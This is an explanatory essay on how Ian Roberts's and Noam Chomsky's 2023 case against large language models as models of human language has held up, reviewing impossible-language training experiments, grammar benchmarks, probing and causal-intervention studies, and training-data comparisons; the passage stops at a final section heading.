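# How Ian Roberts's case against large language models as models of language has held up

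## What Roberts and his co-authors claimed

On 8 March 2023 The New York Times ran an op-ed titled *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. Chomsky founded generative linguistics, which studies grammar as a system of knowledge in the speaker's mind. Roberts is a professor of linguistics at Cambridge, and Watumull was then a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. They wrote about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released the previous November, and its rivals from Google and Microsoft. These chatbots run on large language models, which are very big neural networks that have learned to predict words from vast amounts of text. Roberts and his co-authors concluded that such programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language", and that this difference leaves them with defects nobody can remove. They accepted that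 the programs had uses, such as in computer programming. But they attributed the defects to the design, so their conclusion also covers later models of the same general kind.

Roberts is a comparative syntactician who studies how languages differ in how they build sentences, mostly in the Germanic, Romance and Celtic families. According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Ian Roberts* page, he works on Chomsky's assumption of a universal grammar, an inborn capacity specific to language that needs only simple stimulation from a child's surroundings to develop. That assumption leaves open why languages look so different from one another, and Roberts tries to show that they differ in ways simple enough for a child to detect.

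### How a language model predicts words

During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights so that this word would have scored higher. Basic training consists of repeating this step over billions or trillions of words. Chatbots then go through a further stage that shapes how they answer people. The units are actually tokens, which are frequent strings of characters, and Mendívil-Giró (2026), in *Artificial Knowledge of Language*, puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. He also explains that simple counting could never supply the probabilities because there are too many possible sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and more sequences the length of an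 ordinary sentence than there are particles in the universe. The network therefore has to generalise to text it has not seen.

The two sides disagree about how a language model generalises. Futrell (2026), a linguist at the University of California, Irvine, stresses in slides from January 2026 that these networks can perform complex computations over abstract features, and that the open question is what they do once they have learned to predict text. Calling a model a statistical engine, as Roberts and his co-authors did in their op-ed, describes the task it is trained on but not how it performs that task.

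The same slides give an example of a model's forecast after the words "Colorless green ideas": a probability of 0.3 for "sleep", 0.2 for "are", 0.1 for "live", and 0.02 for "magically". Researchers condense a whole text's worth of such forecasts into one number, the perplexity. For a text of N words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

where each factor is the probability that the model gave to the word that really occurred, in view of the words before it. If the text continues with "sleep", the perplexity on that one word is 1/0.3, or about 3.3; with "magically" it would be 50. Now suppose the text goes on "sleep furiously", and the model gives "furiously" a probability of 0.012. The two probabilities multiply to 0.0036, the square root of that is 0.06, and the perplexity over the two words is 1/0.06, or about 17. On average the model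 was as unsure as if it had to pick among 17 equally likely words. Lower is better. Some texts are harder than others for any reader to predict, though, so a higher perplexity on one language than on another does not by itself show that the model learned it worse.

The green ideas come from Chomsky's early case against statistics. In 1957 he set "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" beside the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would reject both, although speakers can tell at once that only the first is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject his conclusion but concede that raw probability is a poor guide to grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about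 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

The usual remedy is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical point. Futrell and Mahowald use "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The experimenter feeds the model the opening words and checks whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Both sentences have the same context and are equally plausible. A model that looked only at runs of four words or fewer could pass only by luck, because "keys" is too far back. To rule out a general bias towards "are", experimenters add the matching pair with a singular subject, "The key to the cabinet". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical version the higher probability, and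 guessing yields 50 per cent.

### What a child brings to the task

The example of the keys and the cabinet already involves what linguists call hierarchical structure. Words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, and the verb agrees with the main noun of its subject phrase, however many other nouns come between them. Chomsky's best-known illustration is the English yes/no question. "The child is hungry" becomes "Is the child hungry?", and a rule that moves the first "is" in the sentence to the front would produce that result, as would a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "The child who is crying is hungry". Moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the child who crying is hungry?", while moving the main clause's "is" produces "Is the child who is crying hungry?",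 which is what English speakers say.

Simple questions fit both rules equally well. If children still arrive at the structural rule, and seldom or never hear the longer questions that would distinguish the two, then something other than their input must lead them to it. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Its factual premise is a strong claim, and Chomsky holds it firmly. In an interview that appeared the month after the op-ed, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), he said that the data available to young children are sparse and in crucial cases do not exist.

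If he is right about the data, then the child has some inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same evidence. Every learner needs one, including neural networks. Chomsky and Roberts take the further step of concluding that the child's bias is inborn and specific to language. Katzir (2026), a linguist of the same school, compares universal grammar to a programming language and a learning algorithm that all humans share from birth. Such an endowment should also limit which languages children can learn. An example of what linguists call an impossible language is one that places its negation marker after the fourth word of every sentence. It would be easy to describe, but on this view no child could acquire it in the normal way.

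### Four claims about language

The boldest claim in the op-ed is about these limits. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that machine-learning programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". They cited no experiment, but argued from the programs' design that a system that can learn anything cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones. The claim is easy to test by training one kind of network on English and on a systematically distorted English, then comparing how quickly and how well it learns each. Any consistent advantage for the real language would count against "equal facility". A more cautious claim would be that models can eventually learn impossible languages while people cannot, which a difference in speed alone would not refute. Chomsky also made the stronger claim in the Chomsky and Mirfakhraie interview, where he said that the models do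 "just as well" with impossible languages. He likened them to a physicist whose theory lists what happens and what cannot happen without distinguishing between them.

Roberts and his co-authors also contrasted the model with the child. A child, they wrote, develops a grammar "unconsciously, automatically and speedily from minuscule data", with an operating system "completely different" from that of a machine-learning program, which by their account takes in hundreds of terabytes. Researchers can test the importance of the amount of data by training a model on as much text as a child hears and seeing what grammar it acquires. The claim about operating systems is harder to test, because two learners might reach the same grammar by different routes and their sentences would not reveal the difference. To compare the routes, researchers have to look inside the network. They use causal interventions,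 altering a model's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Chomsky later called the quantity of data the minor flaw, though one that makes it absurd to look to language models for an account of acquisition. The major flaw, in his view, concerned impossible languages.

Third, Chomsky and colleagues argued that the programs may well misread a sentence like "John is too stubborn to talk to" because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". This prediction is admirably concrete, even with the hedge, but the inference behind it is weak. They say themselves in the op-ed that a child's grammar is unconscious and that linguists have to work to make it explicit. Most English speakers easily understand the sentence about John but could not state the rule that governs it. Following a rule and explaining it are different abilities, and a model might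 have either one without the other.

The last claim is the most general: that language models predict and do not explain. Roberts and his co-authors wrote that you can describe or predict the fall of an apple when you let go of it, but an explanation adds a cause and a counterfactual, that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. In their view, machine learning posits no causes, and they called prediction without explanation pseudoscience even when it succeeds. This claim combines two questions, whether a model can produce explanations of its own and whether scientists can learn anything about human language by studying the model. Even if models cannot explain anything, scientists might still learn from them, as geneticists have learned a great deal from fruit flies. The op-ed does not state outright that we can learn nothing about the mind from models. Chomsky made that claim when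 he told Mirfakhraie that they are "incapable in principle" of shedding light on how humans acquire language. Still, Futrell and Mahowald cite the op-ed for much the same view, on the ground that a learner so unlike a person, with so much more data, is irrelevant to human language.

Chomsky and colleagues also criticized ChatGPT for refusing to take a stand on moral questions, such as whether it would be right to make Mars habitable, but this criticism is not about language.

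### What evidence could count against them

Experiments can refute a good part of this case. The claims about equal facility, the need for huge amounts of data and the misreading of particular sentences all concern what models do. Test scores can't settle other parts. If true intelligence consists in explanation, and a correct prediction without one is pseudoscience, then a model that answers every question correctly has only made more predictions. Nor can scores settle whether the models' supposed failure to balance creativity with constraint makes them "constitutionally unable" to do so, as Roberts and his co-authors claimed. These philosophical positions may be right, but readers have to judge them by argument because the models' later successes neither confirm nor undermine them.

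Chomsky supported his seemingly philosophical "in principle" verdict with an empirical claim, that models do just as well with impossible languages. If experiments show otherwise, the verdict needs different support.

*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (2024) disputes a premise shared by both sides, that a model's grammatical or ungrammatical output is relevant evidence on whether human grammar is inborn. The paper is aimed mainly at enthusiasts who take the success of language models as proof that grammar needs no innate basis, but it also cites the op-ed as a case of the reverse inference, from the models' failures to an innate capacity. If the objection holds, a model's correct reading of a sentence is not evidence against Chomsky and Roberts, and a misreading would not have supported them either. The objection has less force against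 the claim of equal facility, because that claim is about the models themselves.

### Roberts's own record

Roberts had worked on the subject before 2023. He published with Watumull in 2014 and 2015, on recursion and the philosophy of linguistics, and from October 2018 he led a Cambridge project on the social impact of AI that communicates in language. In *Meet the researcher Ian Roberts*, an interview with the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, he welcomed the project as a chance to think through the linguistic challenges of such technology.

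In the year of the op-ed, Roberts also published a review article with a neurobiologist and a specialist in child language. *Language and learning* (Bolhuis, Crain and Roberts, 2023) defends the view that an autonomous cognitive system in the mind underlies language. They complain of a drift back towards behaviourism, the older psychology that treated learning as a change in behaviour through reinforcement. In the abstract, their opponents hold that people learn language solely by observing external events and pass it on culturally. The abstract does not mention neural networks. It supports the op-ed's account of how children learn language but has no bearing on what a language model can learn.

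Roberts's two co-authors, Bolhuis and Crain, later wrote about AI without him. Cambridge Language Sciences, a research centre at the university, lists a 2024 letter to Nature that they wrote with Sandiway Fong and Andrea Moro, titled "AI doesn't model human language". In 2026 the same four published *Large language models are not about natural language*, where they call the models "useless for linguistics". It is one of 25 commentaries that Behavioral and Brain Sciences printed alongside Futrell and Mahowald's article, and Roberts is not the lead author of any of them.

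Roberts has since endorsed *Artificial Knowledge of Language*, the 2026 volume that Mendívil-Giró edited. In the front matter, he recommends the book to linguists "of all persuasions" as an overview of the "issues (and non-issues)" that language models raise for Chomskyan theory. He singles out the introduction as particularly useful. There, Mendívil-Giró argues that language models model the products of language use, not the knowledge behind it. Roberts's few lines of praise suggest sympathy with that position, though they hardly commit him to every chapter.

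Roberts's published work on language models consists of one op-ed with two co-authors and a paragraph on someone else's book. His university page lists publications up to 2025, and none of the titles is on the subject. He appears not to have responded in print to the experiments that followed the op-ed. The harsher claims made since then, that the models are useless or incapable in principle, came from Chomsky and from Bolhuis and his co-authors.

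## Whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

The op-ed claims both that the programs learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility" and that they are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". The first claim is about how easily a network learns a language in training. The second might mean the same thing, but it might also mean that a network already trained on English cannot tell a sentence that English allows from one that it forbids. On that reading, the second claim could be false even if the first were true, because a network that learned backwards English as easily as English could still, once trained on English, give a backwards sentence a very low probability.

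The op-ed describes no experiment, but Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the op-ed's online text links this passage to their own 2020 paper. In that paper, recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, learned to make verbs agree with their subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

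### Turning English into an impossible language

In *Mission* (2024), Kallini and colleagues, including Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, ran the first large test on transformers. They rewrote every sentence of ordinary English text by a rule. GPT-2 splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, counting the full stop and the three pieces of "bookshelf" ("books", "he" and "lf").

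| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | none | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | one scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Full reversal | last token first | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Word counting | the verb loses its ending, and a singular or plural marker follows four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

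"They clean his very messy bookshelf." also has nine tokens, so the fixed shuffle turns it into "clean They messy books he lf very . his". A learner could in principle work that order out. Each distorted language also has a fair control. The control for word counting puts the same marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The reversed and unreversed texts both contain an extra marker at a random point, but the table omits this marker.

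A little mathematics shows what to expect of an ideal learner. The probability of a whole sentence is the same whichever end you start from:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}) = p(w_1,\dots,w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_{i+1},\dots,w_N)$$

An ideal predictor would therefore reach the same perplexity on reversed English as on English. The same is true of any rewriting that a reader could undo, including the fixed shuffle and the displaced marker, so a difference in perplexity between English and one of these languages reflects something about the learner. Nobody can undo a random shuffle, so it adds uncertainty that no learner could remove.

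### What GPT-2 did with them

Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language five times, with different random starting points. The text came from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to resemble a child's input. Unshuffled English had lower perplexity than every shuffled version throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then by those that reorder tokens only within short stretches. Perplexity for reversed text was much closer to that of its control, and the differences among the languages with markers were "quite minimal".

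Perplexity averages over every token, so it could hide a difficulty with the marker alone. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the marker's surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The marker was least surprising when it stood directly after the verb, and the models trained on that language also reacted most strongly when it was missing. The other models also learned to predict the marker in its unusual position, but less well. They did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words, a difference that wouldn't be expected in people, who don't read in tokens.

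In the last experiment, a causal intervention, the experimenters gave a model the start of a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the plural version, and checked whether it predicted the plural marker. The swap worked at the position of the subject in the lower layers, up to about the third, and at the last token before the marker in higher layers. This held for the natural rule and both counting rules, though the swap's success rate approached 100 per cent sooner for the natural rule, after about 1,500 training steps. GPT-2 apparently learned much the same solution for all three rules.

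### Why the scrambled languages are hard

Bowers and Mitchell accept little of this as evidence against Chomsky. They count only the random and fixed shuffles as clearly harder than English. The random shuffle has no structure to learn, and the fixed shuffle amounts to many random languages, one for each sentence length. They conclude that complexity makes these languages hard, and that no theory would predict otherwise. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, object that every impossible variant was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the results, because the gaps between English and the other variants were real but small.

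Bowers and Mitchell are plainly right about the random shuffle. The fixed shuffle is more interesting because it loses no information, yet GPT-2 still had trouble learning it. That shows a bias, though perhaps a very general one. Kallini and colleagues suspect that the cause is information locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to stand close together. A network trained to predict the next token can easily exploit this tendency, and doing so requires nothing specific to grammar.

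Bowers and Mitchell also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, under which a learning algorithm that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. They therefore expect models to fail on some languages, and count only successes on impossible languages as informative. The theorems are also hard to reconcile with the op-ed's claim that the programs are "unlimited" in what they can learn. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that no learner is unlimited in this way. They add that engineers have for decades kept the designs that handle human language best, so a network's preference for real language is poor evidence about whether children need inborn biases.

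The word-counting language ought to be the most telling, because linguists have long held that grammars never count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a flaw in the comparison. The control puts the marker next to the verb and the impossible language puts it four words away, so the two differ in distance as well as in counting. What linguists claim is that human languages link distant words by way of phrases and never by number. A fair rival would put the marker at a distance that depends on a phrase, for instance at the end of the object:

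- by counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S"
- by phrase: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee"

If a network learned the phrase rule more easily, it would show the same asymmetry as humans. Hunter concedes that building such a language is tricky, because someone has to decide what the object is in every sentence, and linguists disagree about some cases. His objection leaves open how the better test would come out, but it means the counting result is not evidence that GPT-2 has a human-like bias against counting rules.

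Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, take up Hunter's pairs as a task for future models. More broadly, they propose a research programme in which researchers would collect clear cases of possible and impossible languages, train models on matched pairs, work out which biases produce the differences, and state how those biases might correspond to human ones. They would then alter the models, say by limiting their near-perfect memory for earlier words, and repeat the process. Kallini and Potts also treat language learning as a matter of degree, in both people and models. This is a sensible way to do science, but it shifts the question somewhat, because the op-ed made a definite prediction that could be wrong, while in their programme a failure to separate the languages is as useful as a success.

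### Reversed text and other languages

The best support for that prediction comes from experiments with reversed text. Bowers and Mitchell cite a 2024 study by Luo, Ramscar and Love in which models did equally well on forward and backward scientific text. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment in nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for each. They tried full and partial reversals, fixed shuffles, a swap of the first and third tokens, and a marker three tokens after the verb. In most cases GPT-2 learned the distorted language as easily as the real one, and in some it did better on the distorted one.

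Full reversal may not be a very impossible language, since it leaves phrases inside phrases intact. Ziv and colleagues grant this but object that it upsets the relation between pronouns and the words they refer to. They also report about 81 hours of computing at about an hour a run, which allows only one run for each of the nine versions of nine languages, so small differences in either direction could be chance. Still, the partial reversals and the swaps do break up phrases, and GPT-2 mostly handled those too.

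Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, got a result closer to the original one. They trained GPT-2 three times per language on the same sentences translated into 12 languages. The English version had about 10 million words. Average perplexity was lower on every real language than on any of its distortions at every checkpoint, with one exception. It was slightly lower on Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped than on real Italian, but the difference was not significant. For French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the gaps shrank or lost significance as training went on.

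Yang and colleagues also pooled all the languages and found no clean boundary between real and impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English scrambled in groups of three tokens. Ziv and colleagues likewise found that scores varied far more between languages than between a language and its distortions. But perplexities on different languages are not directly comparable, so comparing each language with its own distortions is a better test. The two teams disagree on the results of that test. They used different texts, tokenisers and mixtures of distortions, and nobody has yet established which of these differences matters.

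### Larger models

When Kallini, Yang and Ziv and their colleagues trained models from scratch, they always used GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with just over 0.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported results for models of up to 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity on each distorted language exceeded perplexity on its control. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

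| Distortion | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | 1.1 | −0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Word counting | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that size lets models master impossible languages, and that Chomsky's side was nearer the truth than the small experiments suggested. In their word-counting results, the figure falls from 32.9 per cent for GPT-2 to 1.2 per cent for the largest Qwen model, but most of that fall has nothing to do with size. Qwen with half a billion parameters is already at 2.2 per cent, while Llama, six times as big, is at 13.2. Making Qwen 28 times as big lowers its figure by only one percentage point. The GPT-2 figure is also odd, because Kallini and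 colleagues had found only minimal differences for the same language.

The fixed shuffle still leaves a 17 per cent gap at 14 billion parameters, so even here "equal facility" is too strong. The random shuffle gets no easier as models get larger, and its gap grows slightly within each model family. This is expected mathematically, because a better model gains more from real word order, which randomly shuffled text lacks.

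A larger problem is that the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, respectively. Jia and colleagues only fine-tuned them, which means continuing the training briefly on new material. The models had already learned English vocabulary, grammar and many facts, so they needed to learn only one adjustment to handle a displaced marker. This could narrow the gap between the distorted language and the undistorted control, but the earlier training also favours the control, which could widen it. Either way, the experiment measures how well an English-trained model adapts, whereas a child learning a first language has no earlier language to adapt. Jia and colleagues do not state whether their GPT-2 was trained from scratch, so it may differ from the other models in training as well as in size.

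The same uncertainty applies to a contrary result. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) found that GPT-2 had much more difficulty learning reversed English than normal English. On BabyLM the final loss was 2.81 for English and 3.54 for reversed English. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the perplexities were about 17 and 34. This doubling is hard to reconcile with the 1.1 per cent gap in Jia and colleagues' table, or with the small gap in the original experiment. On a set of 10,000 simple artificial sentences, reversal more than doubled the loss itself. Another distortion put "NOT" at the start or end of a sentence depending on whether it had an even or odd number of words, and on BabyLM this made almost no difference.

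Wang and Ma stress that they ran each condition once, and they don't specify whether their GPT-2 began with random weights or with the ones OpenAI had already trained on English. If it began with the trained weights, it had a large advantage on forward text, and the runs on the small set, at under 200 steps, were perhaps too short to erase it. Their recurrent networks showed hardly any difference between the languages. Wang and Ma attribute this to the design of the network, but pretraining only GPT-2 could produce the same contrast between the two kinds of model. Until someone repeats the experiment from random weights, it is weak evidence that reversed text is hard to learn.

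### Telling good sentences from bad

The studies so far address whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested a different charge, that models cannot distinguish the two at all, on eight already trained models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". "Cold beer" is merely less common, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd in meaning, and "cold laptops" is nonsensical. If a model's surprisal, a measure of how improbable it rates the words, tracked grammar in particular, "water cold" should have raised it most.

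All eight models assigned lower probability to the three deviant endings (ungrammatical, strange and nonsensical) than to the uncommon one. The nonsensical ending was the least probable in every model. The ungrammatical ending was no less probable than the strange one in seven models, and more probable in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues infer that low probability does not reliably indicate that a sentence is ungrammatical.

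That is a fair warning about method, but it doesn't show that models can't tell the difference. "Cold water" and "water cold" form a minimal pair with the same meaning, and the models favoured the right one. Leivada and colleagues agree that models separate well-formed from ill-formed prompts "to a good degree" and that the op-ed's wording needs reconsidering, though they think the models may just be reacting to unfamiliar forms. They also acknowledge that adjectives normally follow nouns in Spanish, which these multilingual models were also trained on. Their test sentences are therefore bad English, not the impossible human language that the op-ed was about.

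### What people do with impossible rules

The argument assumes that people cannot learn these languages, but the evidence for that is limited. In the early 1990s, researchers taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages and relatively impaired general abilities. Chemla and Nefdt recount that neither he nor the comparison groups managed the rules that ignored sentence structure. He also struggled with some constructions that respected structure but were ruled out by the theory of the day.

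Both sides rely more on a brain-scanning study that Musso, Moro and colleagues published in 2003. Participants learned real rules of a foreign language and invented ones that depended on counting word positions. Futrell and Mahowald stress that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately as the real one, and at a similar rate. They suggest that if equal success disqualifies a model, it should disqualify the human participants too. Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Moro, stress that a brain network involving Broca's area, a region associated with grammar, was inhibited only for the impossible rules. They interpret this as showing that people can solve such rules without using the language faculty. Hunter also allows that people may learn a simple counting rule by using other mental abilities.

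The two readings are compatible, since one concerns how well people learn and the other how they do it. But they set different standards for models. If the brain is what matters, equal perplexity on two languages is irrelevant, and the comparison should be of how the network processes each one. GPT-2 seems to have processed the counting rules in much the same way as the natural one, which appears to favour Bolhuis and colleagues. The evidence is weak, because the swaps showed only where the model stored the subject's number, not how it counted to four.

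Testing infants would be the best way to settle the matter, since the op-ed was about how they learn. But Kallini and Potts point out that exposing a child only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical, and that learners in laboratory studies always know another language already.

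## Whether models acquire grammar, and from how much text

A network that learns English more easily than scrambled English might still have learned little English grammar, or might have needed far more text than any child hears. The op-ed's contrast between model and child depends on both points. It says that their operating systems are "completely different" and that the child learns from "minuscule data".

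Models mostly score well on tests of grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the subject. Only 29 of them used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs, but its scores are the easiest to compare across models. The average score was 72 per cent, and the best model matched or beat human judges in seven of 11 categories. Models did best on agreement and worse where grammar depends on meaning, as with reflexive pronouns and quantifiers. Because a high score doesn't show how a model reached it, researchers also look inside the network.

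### Reading a tree from a network's activity

As a transformer processes a sentence, it represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in every layer. A probe is a small program that a researcher trains to read some property from these vectors without changing the model. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built a probe to read a sentence's tree from these vectors. The tree is a diagram in which a line joins each word to the word it depends on.

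The distance between two words in a tree is the number of lines between them. Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree "chef" is one line away from "was" and "store" is four lines away, although "store" stands right beside "was" in the sentence. If the words' vectors lay at matching distances, you could read the tree off them. Raw vectors also carry meaning and much else, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B that picks out some directions and ignores others. Training means choosing the B that makes this sum as small as possible:

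$$\sum_{\text{sentences}}\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

Here N is the number of words in the sentence, h is a word's vector, and d is the distance between two words in a tree from an annotated corpus. In "Dogs chase cats" both nouns depend on the verb, so each noun is at distance 1 from "chase" and distance 2 from the other noun. Suppose B puts "chase" at the point (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree distances exactly. For a new sentence, the program links all the words by the shortest connections available and counts how many of the links are in the correct tree. Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for two early language models, ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines.

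However, the researcher supplies the correct trees when training the probe. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, which is all Hewitt's post concludes. The model might never use it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with more recoverable trees also have better grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models and compared the results with the models' BLiMP scores. They found no significant relation over the whole benchmark or for subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect it. For some of the hardest pairs, they also checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's only 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

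Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found the same gap within a single model, Qwen3-14B. In "John told Mary to leave" the person leaving is Mary, but in "John promised Mary to leave" it is John. A probe recovered the right person from the model's activity every time. When the model itself had to pick the correct paraphrase, it succeeded on 96 per cent of the "told" type but on only 58 per cent (14 out of 24) of the "promised" type, where the nearest noun is the wrong answer. The latter score is close to guessing. The test was tiny, with those 24 sentences spread over three languages, and the probe's perfect score was its best result across many layers.

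This weakens much of the published evidence. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 85 per cent of the probing studies reported finding syntactic information, but only 19 per cent of the research used interventions. The reviewers also suspect that positive results are more likely to be published.

### Changing the activity

Intervening on a model's internal states directly tests whether the model uses them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studied sentences with a displaced phrase, such as "I know who the man liked". "Who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Many linguists think that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share one mechanism for displacing phrases.

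The experimenters ran a model on both sentences and recorded its vectors at the same position, s from the sentence with "who" and b from the one with "that". They then replaced b with

$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

where a is a direction of length one. The formula moves b along that direction until it agrees with s, and leaves everything else in b alone. If the model now expects a full stop after "liked" and no longer expects "him", the direction carries the information that a displaced phrase is waiting for its place. An algorithm finds a suitable direction from a few hundred examples. The real test is to find it with one construction and then apply it to another.

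In Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the directions carried over among seven English constructions, but far less to two controls, one of which was subject-verb agreement. The models had evidently learned something general about displaced phrases, though less general than a textbook rule. The effect weakened when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, a difference that the usual grammatical accounts ignore. Directions from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in parts of two-clause sentences. All the sentences were in English and came from templates.

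The algorithm that searches for the direction may find one that suits only its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that the method's results fluctuated when they changed the vocabulary. They therefore used a simpler intervention, which swaps the activity of whole components without any search. Pythia 1B used the same few attention heads, which pass information from one word to another, in all seven constructions. Two quite different methods thus give evidence of a shared mechanism for displaced phrases. But Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism across eight contexts for "any" and "ever", which are fine after "no" but odd in a plain statement.

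Components that seem to track grammar can also have little effect on a model's predictions. GPT-2 has four attention heads that regularly connect a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to connect it to the wrong noun. In "The flower by the bed is", they made the heads connect "is" to "bed" and checked whether the model now preferred "made" to "blooming". On a scale where 1 means treating the flower as the subject and 0 means treating the bed as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads were the model's mechanism for finding subjects, the average should have dropped below 0.5. The test covered only 48 sentences and one small model, but it suggests that GPT-2 keeps the information in several places.

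Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested whether a model stores a category such as "plural" once or separately for every language. They split the activity of two models with 8 billion parameters into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category and each of 23 languages, they picked the 32 features that most influenced a probe, and up to half of these were the same across languages. Deleting the shared features from Llama 3 cut the probes' accuracy to 61 per cent, close to chance. Raising a single feature during translation often changed the tense, number or gender of the output, though some categories needed more than one feature, and the text sometimes degenerated into nonsense. This is good evidence that the models form abstract categories for word forms, but it doesn't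 show whether they represent phrases within phrases. The shared features also aren't universal grammar in Roberts's sense, because the models acquired them from text in many languages.

These experiments rule out the idea that models have only word-to-word associations. None of them compares a network with a brain, so they cannot settle whether the child's operating system is "completely different".

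### Hundreds of terabytes

The op-ed's figure for the training data is too high. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was trained mainly on 570 gigabytes of web text, filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed raw data. Even the 18 trillion tokens used to train the later Qwen2.5 models come to only about 80 terabytes, assuming 75 words per 100 tokens and six bytes per word.

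The exaggeration hardly affects the argument. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates that a child has experienced roughly 50 million words by the age of five. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 4,500 times as many words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites three estimates for the same age, of 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million words. By any of these estimates, a large model has trained on thousands of times more words than a child has experienced.

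### Training on a child's amount of text

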